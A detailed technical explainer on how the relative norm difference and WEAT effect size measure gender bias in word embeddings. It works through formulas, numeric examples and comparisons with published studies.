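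The limit comes from computing one standard deviation over both lists together. Cohen's d, the most common effect size in psychology, usually divides by the standard deviation within the groups and has no upper limit. For the four jobs, Cohen's d would be 12.7. When both measures use population standard deviations, a Cohen's d of 2 corresponds to a WEAT effect size of 1.41, and a Cohen's d of 4 to only 1.79.

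d reaches 2 whenever all words in X have one score and all words in Y have a lower one. If every word in X scored 0.11 and every word in Y scored 0.10, d would be 2, even though the gap is tiny and both lists are closer to men. Schröder and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with job titles in DistilBERT, a small language model. When they used fewer titles, the association scores separated stereotypically male and female jobs more clearly, but d was lower.

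They also prove that d, like a list's average RND, can be zero when individual words are strongly biased. In the table of splits, for example, each list averages zero when X contains *engineer* and *librarian* and Y contains *mechanic* and *nurse*. If all the words have the same score, d is undefined because the standard deviation is zero. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT can confirm a stereotype but is unsuitable for measuring how strong it is, though they allow that a very large difference between two effect sizes can be informative.

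### Scoring a single word

The two-list test gives no score for one occupation, so Caliskan and colleagues devised a second method, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test. Later researchers often call it single-category WEAT. It divides a word's association score by the standard deviation of that word's cosines with all the words in A and B:

single-category score = s(w, A, B) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B)

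The denominator is different for every word. In the example, *mechanic* has a higher association score than *engineer*, 0.10 against 0.08. But its cosines with the four gender words are also more spread out, so the standardised scores are almost equal, at 1.26 and 1.25 using the sample standard deviation. Caliskan and colleagues used regression instead of a permutation test with this method, to check whether the scores predict a fact about the world.

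Caliskan and colleagues computed scores for 50 occupations from the GloVe vectors, where positive values mean a stronger association with women. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of each occupation in the United States in 2015. Like Garg and colleagues, they shortened job titles to single words and left out those they couldn't shorten. They also scored 50 names that both women and men use, such as *Kelly* and *Jordan*, and found a correlation of 0.84 with women's share of each name in the 1990 census. They suggest that the age of the census data may explain the weaker correlation.

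A correlation of 0.90 corresponds to an r-squared of 0.81, well above any that Garg and colleagues found between RND and employment. The two studies used different occupations and gender words, so this doesn't show that single-category WEAT is the better score. The choice of embedding affected Caliskan and colleagues' scores less than it affected RND. Their occupation scores from GloVe and word2vec had a correlation of 0.88.

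### Does WEAT overestimate bias?

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Part of their case concerns lists of one word. If X and Y each contain a single word, the population standard deviation is exactly half the difference between the two scores. Dividing the difference by half of itself always gives 2 or −2, unless the scores are equal. (The sample version always gives 1.41 or −1.41.)

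It is easy to manufacture a WEAT result through the choice of words. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that *door* was more associated with men than *curtain* was when the gender words were *masculine* and *feminine*, but more associated with women when they were *woman* and *man*. Both effect sizes had the maximum magnitude of 2. The effect size for *dog* and *cat* with *womanly* and *manly* also had a magnitude of 2, although the test statistic was just 0.001.

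Ethayarajh and colleagues describe these results as highly significant because p was 0. That part of the argument is weak because two words allow only two splits, and p is 0 only because the formula leaves out ties. If ties are counted, the smallest possible p is 0.5.

Caliskan and colleagues never ran the test with one-word target lists. Their shortest target lists have six words, and they explain that comparing single words is too noisy because most words have several meanings. They state in their 2016 preprint that WEAT can only compare sets of words. Using one word per list is therefore a misuse of the method, but the underlying problem remains with two words per list, where random splits of the four words give d a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation falls to 0.28 only with 25 words per list. The reversal for *door* also shows that the choice of gender words can change the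 sign of a result, and longer target lists don't fix that.

The other objection is that word frequency can distort the cosine. In the models that Ethayarajh and colleagues analyse, a word that is equally linked to *he* and *she* in the text has the same dot product with both vectors. But more frequent words tend to have longer vectors, and the cosine divides by length. Suppose the word's vector has length 4 and a dot product of 2 with both pronouns, while *he* has length 5 and *she* has length 4. The cosines are 2/20 = 0.10 with *he* and 2/16 = 0.125 with *she*, so the word appears closer to women only because *he* is more common.

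Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that this often goes unnoticed for gender, because pairs such as *man* and *woman* have roughly equal frequencies in most text. Subtracting Y from X also helps, because if frequency shifts the scores of both lists by the same amount, the shift cancels out of d. It doesn't cancel when one list is closer to gender words in general, as job titles might be in comparison with names of sciences, or in single-category scores, which have no second list. Later studies have found frequency effects in real embeddings, so the frequencies of the gender words are worth checking.

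The proof shows only that a neutral word can get a nonzero score, which doesn't justify the word "overestimates". For a biased word, the same distortion can make the bias look larger or smaller, depending on which group's words are more common. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) nevertheless repeats the claim of overestimation as proven.

Ethayarajh and colleagues' criticism of the p-value is harder to answer. An association based on a handful of co-occurrences may be an accident, while one based on thousands probably isn't. Word vectors don't record those counts, so a researcher can't distinguish the two cases by shuffling the vectors and has to check the counts in the training text.

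### Gender words in either role

The gender words are A and B in the mathematics and science tests, but in the career test, men's and women's names are X and Y. Later researchers sometimes reverse these roles. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes the career test with career and family words as X and Y. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) gives gender words as an example of X and Y, and art and science words as an example of A and B.

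Swapping the roles doesn't change the numerator of d. Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, part of the documentation for a software package, shows why. For unit-length vectors, the numerator is the dot product of two differences, which is the same in either order:

(average vector of X − average vector of Y) · (average vector of A − average vector of B)

The standard deviation does change, because after the swap it measures how much the gender words differ in their association with the two kinds of job, rather than how much the jobs differ in their association with gender. In the four-job example, the same sixteen cosines give scores of +0.17 for *he*, +0.01 for *man*, −0.17 for *she* and −0.01 for *woman*. The difference between the means is still 0.18, but the sample standard deviation rises from 0.105 to 0.139, so d falls from 1.72 to 1.29.

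The permutation test changes too, because it now shuffles the gender words and keeps the jobs fixed. A small p-value for the career test means that the split between men's and women's names matters for these particular career and family words, whereas with the roles reversed it means that the split between career and family words matters for these particular names. Two studies can therefore report different WEAT effect sizes from identical word lists and vectors.

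## How are the two scores related mathematically?

For a single word, the relative norm difference (RND) is close to the WEAT association score with its sign reversed. The two differ because RND also includes a constant that depends on the gender words and a divisor that varies from word to word. The WEAT effect size d is calculated from the same association scores but removes their overall level and scale, so it can differ much more from an average RND.

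### From distances to cosines

Assume that every word vector has length 1 and that the group vectors v_A (men) and v_B (women) are plain averages, as in Garg and colleagues' definition. The squared distances from a neutral word w to the two group vectors are

|w − v_A|² = 1 + |v_A|² − 2 (w · v_A)

|w − v_B|² = 1 + |v_B|² − 2 (w · v_B)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the 1s:

|w − v_A|² − |w − v_B|² = |v_A|² − |v_B|² − 2 (w · v_A − w · v_B)

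The last bracket is the association score s(w, A, B) because, for vectors of length 1, the dot product of w with the average of a list equals the average cosine between w and the words in the list.

The left side is a difference of two squares, and p² − q² = (p − q)(p + q). Here p − q is RND, so dividing both sides by p + q gives

RND(w) = [ |v_A|² − |v_B|² − 2 s(w, A, B) ] / [ |w − v_A| + |w − v_B| ]

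In the earlier example, both group vectors had a squared length of 0.48, and *nurse* had dot products of 0.15 with v_A and 0.25 with v_B. Its association score is −0.10, so the numerator is 0 + 0.20. The denominator is 1.0863 + 0.9899 = 2.0762, and their quotient is +0.096, as before.

The denominator depends on how close a word is to both male and female words. It is 2.26 for a word with dot products of 0.05 and 0.15, and 1.87 for a word with dot products of 0.25 and 0.35. Both words have an association score of −0.10, but their RNDs are +0.088 and +0.107. The two measures can therefore rank words with similar scores differently. For example, a third word with dot products of 0.25 and 0.34 has an association score of −0.09, which is weaker than the first word's, but a higher RND of +0.096.

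These differences are small compared with the differences in s between words, so RND is roughly −s when the group vectors have equal length. Garg and colleagues compared RND with a version that uses dot products, which is exactly −s for each word. For gender, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.994 to 0.998. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so these results don't show that the two versions agree on which gender a word is closer to.

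### The offset and the reversal of sign

The term |v_A|² − |v_B|² is the same for every neutral word. It is an offset that depends on how tightly each list of gender words clusters. For a list of n words,

|v_A|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average cosine between different words in A)

The less similar the words in a gender's list are, the shorter their average vector is. A shorter average is closer to the origin, which also brings it closer to a typical neutral word. The difference in length between the two averages therefore moves every RND score toward the gender whose listed words are less similar.

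In this invented example, the words for women are slightly more varied than the words for men:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between different words, 20 words per list | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Squared length of the group vector | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Dot product with the neutral word | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Distance from the neutral word | √1.06 = 1.0296 | √1.04 = 1.0198 |

The association score is 0.22 − 0.21 = +0.01, which places the word closer to men, but RND is 1.0296 − 1.0198 = +0.010, which places it closer to women. The scores disagree because the offset contributes +0.04 in the formula, which outweighs the association score's contribution of −0.02.

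With these lists, RND is zero when s is 0.02, which is half the offset. For any word with an association score between 0 and 0.02, the two scores indicate opposite directions of bias. A word with s = 0 and dot products of 0.20 has an RND of +0.019. Strongly gendered words have the same direction of bias under both scores, since an offset of 0.04 is too small to reverse an association score of 0.10.

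The words with s = 0 lie on a flat boundary through the origin, perpendicular to the line between v_A and v_B. The words with RND = 0 lie on a parallel boundary through the midpoint of v_A and v_B. The boundaries coincide only if the group vectors have equal length.

An offset can arise from choices unrelated to the neutral words, such as the length of each gender list. Suppose the average cosine between different words is 0.45 in both lists, but the men's list has 20 words and the women's only 10. The squared length is then 0.478 for the men's average vector and 0.505 for the women's, which moves a typical RND score about 0.013 toward men.

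An odd word in a list can also affect RND. The women's list in Garg and colleagues' preprint contains *femen* where the men's list has *males*, apparently a slip for *females*. If an embedding has a vector for *femen*, that vector is probably unlike those for *aunt* and *daughter*, so it shortens v_B and pushes RND toward women. It may also lower a neutral word's average cosine with the women's list, which pushes RND toward men.

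An offset of −0.05 to −0.06 would be enough to explain the negative RND of neutral-rated traits in the 1990s embedding, even if their association scores were zero. Garg and colleagues' check on the variation within each list is relevant to this offset because the variance, summed over all the entries of the vectors, is exactly 1 − |v_A|² for the men's list. The offset is therefore the women's total variance minus the men's.

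However, their chart shows the average variance per entry, so with 300 entries per word vector, an offset of 0.04 would appear as a gap of only 0.00013 between the lines. Computing the lengths of the two group vectors for each decade would be a more direct check.

A drift of about 0.01 per decade in the offset could also produce the reported trend of 0.005 per decade for competence words. But it would have moved appearance words by about the same amount, and those showed no significant trend. A drifting offset is therefore possible but not the most likely explanation.

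Rescaling the group vectors to unit length removes the offset but creates a third score, which compares the word's cosine similarity to each of the two averages. WEFE, a software library for measuring bias in embeddings, offers this comparison as an option for RND. In the example, the cosines are 0.311 for men and 0.310 for women, so the word is almost neutral. If the word's dot product with v_B were 0.215 instead of 0.21, the rescaled version would put it closer to women, while s would be +0.005, still closer to men. When a word is this near the boundary, calling it neutral is safer than relying on the sign of any one score.

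### What the effect size discards

The effect size d stays the same if every association score s changes to k × s + c, for any positive k and any constant c. The constant c cancels out of the difference between the mean scores of X and Y, and it doesn't affect the standard deviation. The factor k multiplies both the difference and the standard deviation, so it cancels when one is divided by the other.

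Both kinds of change affect RND for the four jobs in the WEAT example. *Engineer* and *mechanic* (X) had association scores of 0.08 and 0.10, and *nurse* and *librarian* (Y) had −0.10 and −0.08. The RND calculation for this example assumes that both group vectors have a squared length of 0.48 and that each job's two dot products average 0.22.

| Association scores | Average RND of X | Average RND of Y | d |
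|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.088 | +0.088 | 1.72 |
| All divided by ten | −0.009 | +0.009 | 1.72 |
| All increased by 0.20 | −0.287 | −0.108 | 1.72 |

In the second row, the jobs have lost nine-tenths of their association with gender. In the third, all four jobs have moved toward men, and *nurse* and *librarian* are now more associated with men than with women.

A study that uses d to compare two groups of occupations could miss two kinds of change. Debiasing, which alters an embedding to reduce its gender associations, might shrink all the scores by a similar factor. A newspaper might also start to use *he* for workers of every kind, which could move all occupations toward men. If Y contained words other than occupations, such as names of animals, d could detect the shift toward men, because only X would move.

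The scores differ mainly because they combine words differently, not because one uses distances and the other cosines. If RND replaces the association score in the formula for d, the result for the original four jobs is −1.72, which is the same size as the original d but has the opposite sign because RND uses the opposite convention. Taking the difference between two lists removes most of the offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes most of the effect of the denominator.

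Making one word more extreme can lower d. If *mechanic* moves from 0.10 to 0.30, the average RND of X moves from −0.088 to −0.188, but d falls from 1.72 to 1.51 because the standard deviation grows by a larger proportion than the mean difference.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) give a more extreme example using BERT in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*. They report d = 1.73 with *footballer* and *bishop* in X and *hairdresser* and *sociologist* in Y. When they replace *bishop* with *lawmaker* and *sociologist* with *nurse*, which they describe as more strongly stereotyped, they report a d of almost exactly zero.

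That second figure can't be right if the words are ordered as described. When both words in X score at least as high as both words in Y, d is at least 1 with the sample standard deviation, and it equals 1 when three words have the same score and one differs. So d can fall as a stereotype gets stronger, but it can't fall to zero while the two lists' scores don't overlap.

### One list or two

An average RND measures which gender a list of words is closer to. The WEAT effect size measures whether two lists differ in their closeness to men and women. Schröder and colleagues' 2021 draft describes these as two kinds of bias: *skew*, in which the words lean toward the same gender on average, and *stereotype*, in which some words lean more toward one gender than others do.

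The proof that d is not sensitive to skew uses two words with the same nonzero association score. This is a weak example because d is undefined in that case, although the proof treats it as zero. A better example has scores of 0.10 and 0.20 in both lists, so that every word is closer to men than to women, and d is defined and equal to zero. An average RND reflects this skew, but not stereotypes that cancel within a list.

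In the draft, Schröder and colleagues also tested the distinction experimentally by retraining BERT 330 times on short sentences about 258 occupations. They controlled how often each occupation appeared with a male or female pronoun, varying both the average share of male pronouns and how much that share differed between occupations. They then compared several bias scores with the probabilities that each retrained model assigned to male and female pronouns.

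Only the skew score was significantly related to the average probability, with an r-squared of 0.21. This score is the average association score divided by the distance between the group vectors, so it is similar to an average RND. The effect size d was instead significantly related to the spread of the probabilities across occupations.

Schröder and colleagues sorted the occupations into X and Y using human stereotype ratings but assigned the pronoun shares at random, so the two lists did not match the bias they had trained into the models. This mismatch could weaken the relationship between d and the spread. It doesn't explain why d failed to track the average, because that failure follows from the formula. Even the skew score, with an r-squared of 0.21, left most of the variation unexplained.

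### Why vector length affects only RND

The formula changes only slightly when the vectors do not have unit length. The squared length of w replaces the 1 in both squared distances, and it cancels in the same way:

RND(w) = [ |v_A|² − |v_B|² − 2 w · (v_A − v_B) ] / [ |w − v_A| + |w − v_B| ]

Doubling the length of every vector quadruples the numerator and doubles the denominator, so RND doubles. The cosines, association scores and d stay the same.

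Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez (2024), in *Unpacking Bias*, took a widely used set of GloVe vectors with 300 numbers per word and computed several gender bias scores before and after rescaling every vector to length 1.

| Score | Original vectors | Unit-length vectors |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.1832 | 0.0252 |
| Relational inner product association | 0.2274 | 0.0344 |
| WEAT, not standardised | 0.8446 | 0.8446 |
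| WEAT effect size | 0.6556 | 0.6556 |

Rescaling the vectors reduced RND by a factor of seven without changing their directions. The relational inner product association, Ethayarajh and colleagues' alternative to WEAT, fell by a similar factor because it uses dot products. RND values from rescaled and original vectors are therefore not comparable, which is easy to overlook because Garg and colleagues rescale their vectors but WEFE does not by default. Some debiasing methods also begin by rescaling the vectors, which can lower RND before they remove any association with gender.

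The original vectors in a real embedding have different lengths, so rescaling them changes more than the units. Longer vectors have more influence on a group average, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors. If the words for men are more common than the words for women, v_A may be longer for that reason alone, and the offset then shifts every neutral word's score toward women. The effect is strongest for neutral words with short vectors. As a word's length approaches zero, its RND approaches |v_A| − |v_B|, whatever its direction.

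Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless argue against discarding length, because it contains information about the training text. In an idealised model of word2vec, the dot product of a word's original vector with the difference *he* − *she* is proportional to

log [ p(w | *he*) / p(w | *she*) ]

This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is to appear near *he* than near *she*. The relationship no longer holds once the vectors are rescaled.

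Schröder and colleagues reply in their 2021 draft that this definition of bias concerns co-occurrence in the training text, and that it is unclear how much vector length affects fairness when people use the embedding. Some applications, such as grouping similar documents, use cosines directly. Rescaling also gives each neutral word the same weight in a list average.

Both positions are reasonable, but neither is a good reason to compute RND from the original vectors. RND's offset and denominator also depend on vector length, so RND does not preserve the simple relationship with co-occurrence. A researcher who wants to keep the co-occurrence information should use the dot product, and one who wants to compare directions should first rescale the vectors to the same length.

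### When can researchers compare the size of two scores?

Schröder and colleagues (2024) define two formal criteria for bias scores. A score is *magnitude-comparable* if, for a fixed number of neutral words, its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on the choice of gender words. A score is *unbiased-trustworthy* if it takes its "no bias" value exactly when every neutral word is equally similar to both groups.

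| Score | Same limits for any gender words | "No bias" exactly when every word is equally similar to both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Association score of one word | No | Yes |
| WEAT effect size d | Yes | No |
| RND of one word | No | Only if the group vectors have equal length |
| Average RND of a list | No | No |

The first two rows are results from Schröder and colleagues, who don't analyse RND. The other two rows follow from the RND formula. RND can't exceed the distance between v_A and v_B, which depends on the gender words, and scores within a list can cancel each other out.

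The name "magnitude-comparable" is misleading for d. Schröder and colleagues present fixed limits as a necessary condition for comparing embeddings, but such limits are not sufficient, since d can be the same in two embeddings even when the associations in one are ten times as strong as in the other.

Their 2021 draft proposes a way to give the association score fixed limits, by dividing it by the distance between the group vectors:

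s(w, A, B) / |v_A − v_B| = cos(w, v_A − v_B)

The rescaled score lies between −1 and 1. Within one embedding, rescaling divides every word's score by the same number, so it leaves the ranking unchanged and helps only in comparisons between embeddings. Schröder and colleagues tested this with groups of five BERT models that they had retrained using the same pronoun shares. Rescaling modestly reduced the difference between models in the spread of the words' scores, from 15% with the original association score to 12%. For the models' own pronoun probabilities, the difference was 10%.

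Dividing the association score by the distance between the group vectors also changes what the score means. Suppose a word scores 0.02 in an embedding where the group vectors are 0.2 apart, and 0.08 in another where they are 0.8 apart. The rescaled score is 0.10 in both. Rescaling is useful for comparing how closely the word follows the direction that separates men from women, but it hides that the first embedding barely separates the two groups. Dividing RND by the same distance would also keep it between −1 and 1, but the offset would remain.

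The final table compares an average RND with d for vectors that the researcher has not rescaled. Their lengths stay the same in every row except the third.

| Change in the embedding | Average RND of a list | WEAT effect size d |
|---|---|---|
| All association scores shrink by the same factor | Changes | Stays the same |
| All association scores move toward men by the same amount | Changes | Stays the same |
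| All vectors become longer or shorter, with no change in direction | Changes | Stays the same |
| One gender list becomes tighter, with no change in association scores | Changes | Stays the same |
| Scores within a list spread out around the same average | Barely changes | Changes |

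## How closely do the two scores agree across embeddings and word lists?

For single words, the relative norm difference (RND) agrees almost perfectly with the association score used to calculate WEAT. Agreement with the WEAT effect size d is harder to measure, because d is defined only for a pair of word lists. In the main direct comparison, which ranked seven embeddings by gender bias, the RND and d rankings had a correlation of 0.75.

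These results concern different kinds of agreement. Two scores can rank the words in one embedding the same way but disagree about which pair of word lists shows the stronger stereotype, or which of several embeddings is most biased.

### Word by word

Garg and colleagues scored the same words with Euclidean distance and with cosine similarity, then correlated the results. They did this for the Google News vectors and for the historical vectors from the 1990s. Besides men and women, they compared white and Asian Americans, using lists of surnames such as *harris* and *chen*.

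| Embedding | Neutral words | Men and women | White and Asian Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | Occupations | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| Google News | Personality traits | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| 1990s | Occupations | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| 1990s | Personality traits | 0.994 | 0.999 |

Even with correlations this high, the two scores can rank some words differently. If the scores jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation r, they order a fraction arccos(r)/π of all word pairs differently. That is 2% of pairs for r = 0.998, 3.5% for 0.994 and 7.4% for 0.973. The full list of 76 occupations contains 2,850 pairs, so the scores would disagree on the order of about 57 pairs at 0.998 and about 210 at 0.973. Most of these pairs would be words with nearly equal scores. The disagreements could change a list of the ten most gendered occupations, but they would hardly affect a regression on employment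 figures.

The two scores agree least for occupations and surnames in Google News. One possible reason is a larger offset between the two group vectors, which would make RND's divisor affect even words with no association. Garg and colleagues don't report the lengths of the group vectors, which would show whether this is the reason.

In their discussion, Garg and colleagues mention WEAT as an alternative and add that their score, RND, agrees with other possible metrics. The table compares RND with only one alternative, the difference in cosine similarity before any standardisation, so it doesn't show that RND agrees with the WEAT effect size. The correlations don't carry over to single-category WEAT either, because its divisor differs from word to word.

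The table also applies only to vectors of unit length. Suppose two word vectors point in the same direction but have lengths 1 and 6. They have the same cosine with every gender word, so their association scores are identical. But if both group vectors have length 2, and the words' cosines with them are 0.2 for men and 0.1 for women, RND is −0.095 for the short vector and −0.199 for the long one. In a real example from the WEFE documentation, the RND of *home* is 0.173 with the original vectors and 0.040 after rescaling.

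Another way to compare the formulas is by how well their scores match people's beliefs. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked 247 online workers to rate 57 kinds of people, such as nurses, judges and bullies, on seventeen scales covering gender, age, race, strength, goodness and associations with institutions such as the family. They added three older sets of ratings, then compared all the ratings with scores from twelve embeddings and five scoring methods, including Garg and colleagues' method.

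Across all combinations, the average correlation between embedding and survey was only 0.32. The choice of embedding could lower it by as much as 0.35. For gender, replacing words like *he* and *she* with the labels on the survey's own scale lowered it by about 0.5. Changing the scoring method made little difference, and even the methods Joseph and Morgan found most scientifically appealing improved results only marginally.

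This suggests that a researcher who wants to improve a word-level score should look first at the embedding and the gender words. It is weaker evidence that the scoring methods agree, because two scores can match a survey equally well while making different errors. The five methods also don't include d.

Joseph and Morgan then checked how often the embedding put pairs in the same order as the survey, counting only pairs that the survey separated fairly clearly. For an older set of gender ratings of occupations, the order matched for 82.1% of pairs with the best-fitting combination of embedding, word list and method. Accuracy was almost perfect for the most extreme beliefs and much more variable for those near the middle of a scale. So neither RND nor the association score is very reliable for the words on which they are most likely to disagree.

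### List by list

The WEAT effect size d compares two word lists, so its closest equivalent for unit-length vectors is the difference between the lists' average RNDs. These two scores can still disagree because d divides by a standard deviation that varies from one pair of lists to the next.

Suppose that mathematics and arts words differ by 0.04 in their mean association scores, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that technical and caring jobs differ by 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The difference in average RND is about twice as large for the jobs. Yet d is 1.33 for mathematics and arts and 1.00 for the jobs, so which stereotype looks stronger depends on the score. With one-word lists, like those Ethayarajh and colleagues used, d always has its maximum size, however small the difference in RND.

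Azarpanah and Farhadloo (2021), in *Measuring Biases of Word Embeddings*, tested whether the choice of distance measure matters. They reran all ten of Caliskan and colleagues' tests, keeping the formula for d but swapping the cosine for other measures, including Manhattan and Mahalanobis distance. They also replaced the mean over each list of attribute words with the median, minimum or maximum. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the entries of two vectors. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how the gender words spread out in each direction.

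Here are the effect sizes for the three gender tests. The first four columns of results use the mean.

| Test | Embedding | Cosine | Euclidean | Manhattan | Mahalanobis | Euclidean, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | GloVe | 1.81 | 1.80 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.75 |
| Career and family | word2vec | 1.89 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.21 | 1.88 |
| Mathematics and arts | GloVe | 1.06 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
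| Mathematics and arts | word2vec | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Science and arts | GloVe | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Science and arts | word2vec | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 0.40 | 1.09 |

Replacing the cosine with Euclidean distance changes d by at most 0.05 in these tests. Over all ten tests, the cosine and Euclidean effect sizes correlate at about 0.99 in GloVe and 0.97 in word2vec. Azarpanah and Farhadloo report only absolute values, so these correlations don't show whether the two measures ever disagreed on the direction of bias.

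Replacing the mean with the median changes the effect size much more than replacing cosines with Euclidean distances. For mathematics and arts, using the median lowers the Euclidean effect size from 1.10 to 0.65 in GloVe and from 0.92 to 0.45 in word2vec.

Azarpanah and Farhadloo write in their abstract that Euclidean distance shows the largest bias, but in their conclusion they say that cosine does. For fixed word vectors, the two measures differ too little to support either ranking. With the mean, the average effect size over the ten tests is 1.39 for cosine and 1.41 for Euclidean distance in GloVe, and 1.13 for both in word2vec.

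The two measures can differ more in context-dependent models. In GPT, an early language model, a test comparing European American and African American names gives a score of 0.09 with the cosine, which indicates almost no bias, and a statistically significant 0.70 with Euclidean distance. For the gender tests in GPT, the largest difference between the measures is 0.17.

Azarpanah and Farhadloo average the distances to the individual gender words and standardise the result, whereas RND measures the distance to a group vector, so none of these scores is RND. Their experiment rules out the distance measure as a major source of disagreement in GloVe and word2vec, but it doesn't test the effect of leaving out the standard deviation or the second list.

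### Embedding by embedding

Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez (2020), in *WEFE*, compared RND with d directly by ranking seven public embeddings from least to most biased on four scores. The other two were WEAT's unstandardised test statistic and relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB). To compute RNSB, the researcher trains a classifier to distinguish two lists of neutral words, then measures how unevenly it classifies the words for different groups.

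Badilla and colleagues prepared 25 queries, seven on gender, nine on ethnicity and nine on religion. Each query had two lists of group words and two lists of neutral words. RND accepts only one neutral list at a time, so the software split each query into two for that score. They averaged the absolute values of the scores over the queries and ranked the embeddings by the result. These are the ranks for gender, with the average scores in brackets. Rank 1 is the least biased.

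| Embedding | RND | WEAT effect size d | WEAT test statistic | RNSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News, debiased for gender | 1 (0.00) | 1 (0.08) | 1 (0.16) | 3 (0.03) |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 2 (0.01) | 2 (0.20) | 2 (0.37) | 1 (0.02) |
| fastText, Wikipedia and news | 3 (0.02) | 4 (0.47) | 5 (0.71) | 2 (0.02) |
| word2vec, Google News | 4 (0.08) | 6 (0.82) | 7 (0.90) | 4 (0.14) |
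| GloVe, Twitter | 5 (0.13) | 3 (0.41) | 3 (0.50) | 5 (0.23) |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | 6 (0.18) | 7 (0.84) | 4 (0.66) | 6 (0.29) |
| LexVec, Common Crawl | 7 (0.33) | 5 (0.71) | 6 (0.79) | 7 (0.32) |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how similar two rankings are. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

The ranks that RND and d give the seven embeddings differ by 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2. The squared differences add up to 14, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 84/336 = 0.75. The other queries have lower values of ρ.

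| Queries | RND and d | RND and WEAT test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Ethnicity | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Religion | 0.32 | −0.25 |
| All 25 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Badilla and colleagues describe the correlations for gender as high and conclude that the scores are consistent for that kind of bias. This is somewhat generous, since the lowest of the six correlations, between the WEAT test statistic and RNSB, is only 0.43. But the two versions of WEAT, d and the test statistic, have a correlation of 0.79, and RND correlates with d almost as strongly.

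With only seven embeddings, these correlations are imprecise. If the two gender rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.75 would still occur about 7% of the time. Rough 95% confidence intervals are 0 to 0.96 for gender and −0.54 to 0.88 for ethnicity, so the data don't firmly support the conclusion that the scores agree better on gender than on ethnicity.

The correlation for gender also depends heavily on two embeddings. All four scores place the debiased word2vec vectors and ConceptNet Numberbatch, which combines text with a database of general knowledge, among the three least biased. Without these two, the correlation between RND and d falls to 0.30, and the two scores rank only six of the ten pairs of remaining embeddings in the same order. The scores can separate embeddings with very little measured gender bias from the rest, but they rank the others much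 less consistently.

Google News, for example, ranks fourth on RND but sixth on d. It is almost as biased as the GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and newswire when measured by d (0.82 against 0.84), but less than half as biased when measured by RND (0.08 against 0.18).

### How vector length may have affected the RND ranking

The RND rankings for gender and ethnicity are identical, and the ranking for religion is the same except that the two GloVe embeddings swap places. The rankings by d change much more, with a correlation of 0.50 between gender and ethnicity and 0.57 between gender and religion. The consistency of the RND rankings could mean that some embeddings contain more bias of every kind, but it could also reflect a general property of the vectors, such as their length.

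The two versions of the Google News vectors help to distinguish these explanations, because the debiasing method was designed to remove gender associations only.

| Queries | RND, original | RND, debiased | d, original | d, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Ethnicity | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Religion | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

As expected, d falls sharply for gender and stays at 0.19 for ethnicity and religion. RND falls by at least 80% in all three cases. Removing gender associations is unlikely to have also removed most of the ethnic and religious ones without affecting d. More plausibly, the debiased vectors are shorter, which would lower RND but not d. Badilla and colleagues don't mention rescaling the vectors, and WEFE doesn't rescale them by default.

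Badilla and colleagues write that the two versions differ much less for ethnicity and religion than for gender. That is true of d and the WEAT test statistic, but the absolute differences in RND are larger for ethnicity and religion than for gender.

If length affected the RND scores, the 0.75 correlation is between d and a mixture of bias and vector length. Repeating the study with unit-length vectors would leave d unchanged but could change the order of the RND scores, and it isn't clear whether the correlation would rise or fall. Garg and colleagues' near-perfect correlations come from unit-length vectors, but they don't help predict the result because they compare words within one embedding.

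The study's design creates other differences between the scores. For gender, the queries use words for men and women as the lists X and Y, so the standard deviation in d measures variation among the gender words instead of the neutral words. An embedding in which science and arts words are both closer to the words for men could have a high RND and a low d. Taking absolute values also removes the direction of the bias, so the two scores could give an embedding the same rank even if they differ on which gender its neutral words are closer to.

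List length also matters because the WEAT test statistic is a sum over words, so queries with long lists of group words can dominate its average across queries. This may partly explain why the GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and newswire rank fourth on the test statistic but last on d. Badilla and colleagues also define RND as a sum, but an early version of WEFE averages the distances by default.

The correlation of 0.79 for all 25 queries overstates how well the two scores agree on particular types of bias. The correlations for the three individual types are all lower, and two are below 0.4. Combining the queries averages out some of the variation in d from one type of bias to another, while the RND ranking was nearly constant to begin with.

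### Later comparisons

Later research has added little direct evidence on how RND relates to d. Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez (2024) computed both, but only for one set of GloVe vectors, so their results can't show how well the two scores agree across embeddings. In their 2025 paper on the current version of the WEFE library, Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues write that bias scores remain difficult to compare because most take different inputs and produce incompatible outputs. The library makes it easy to run several scores on the same word lists, but the paper contains no new correlations.

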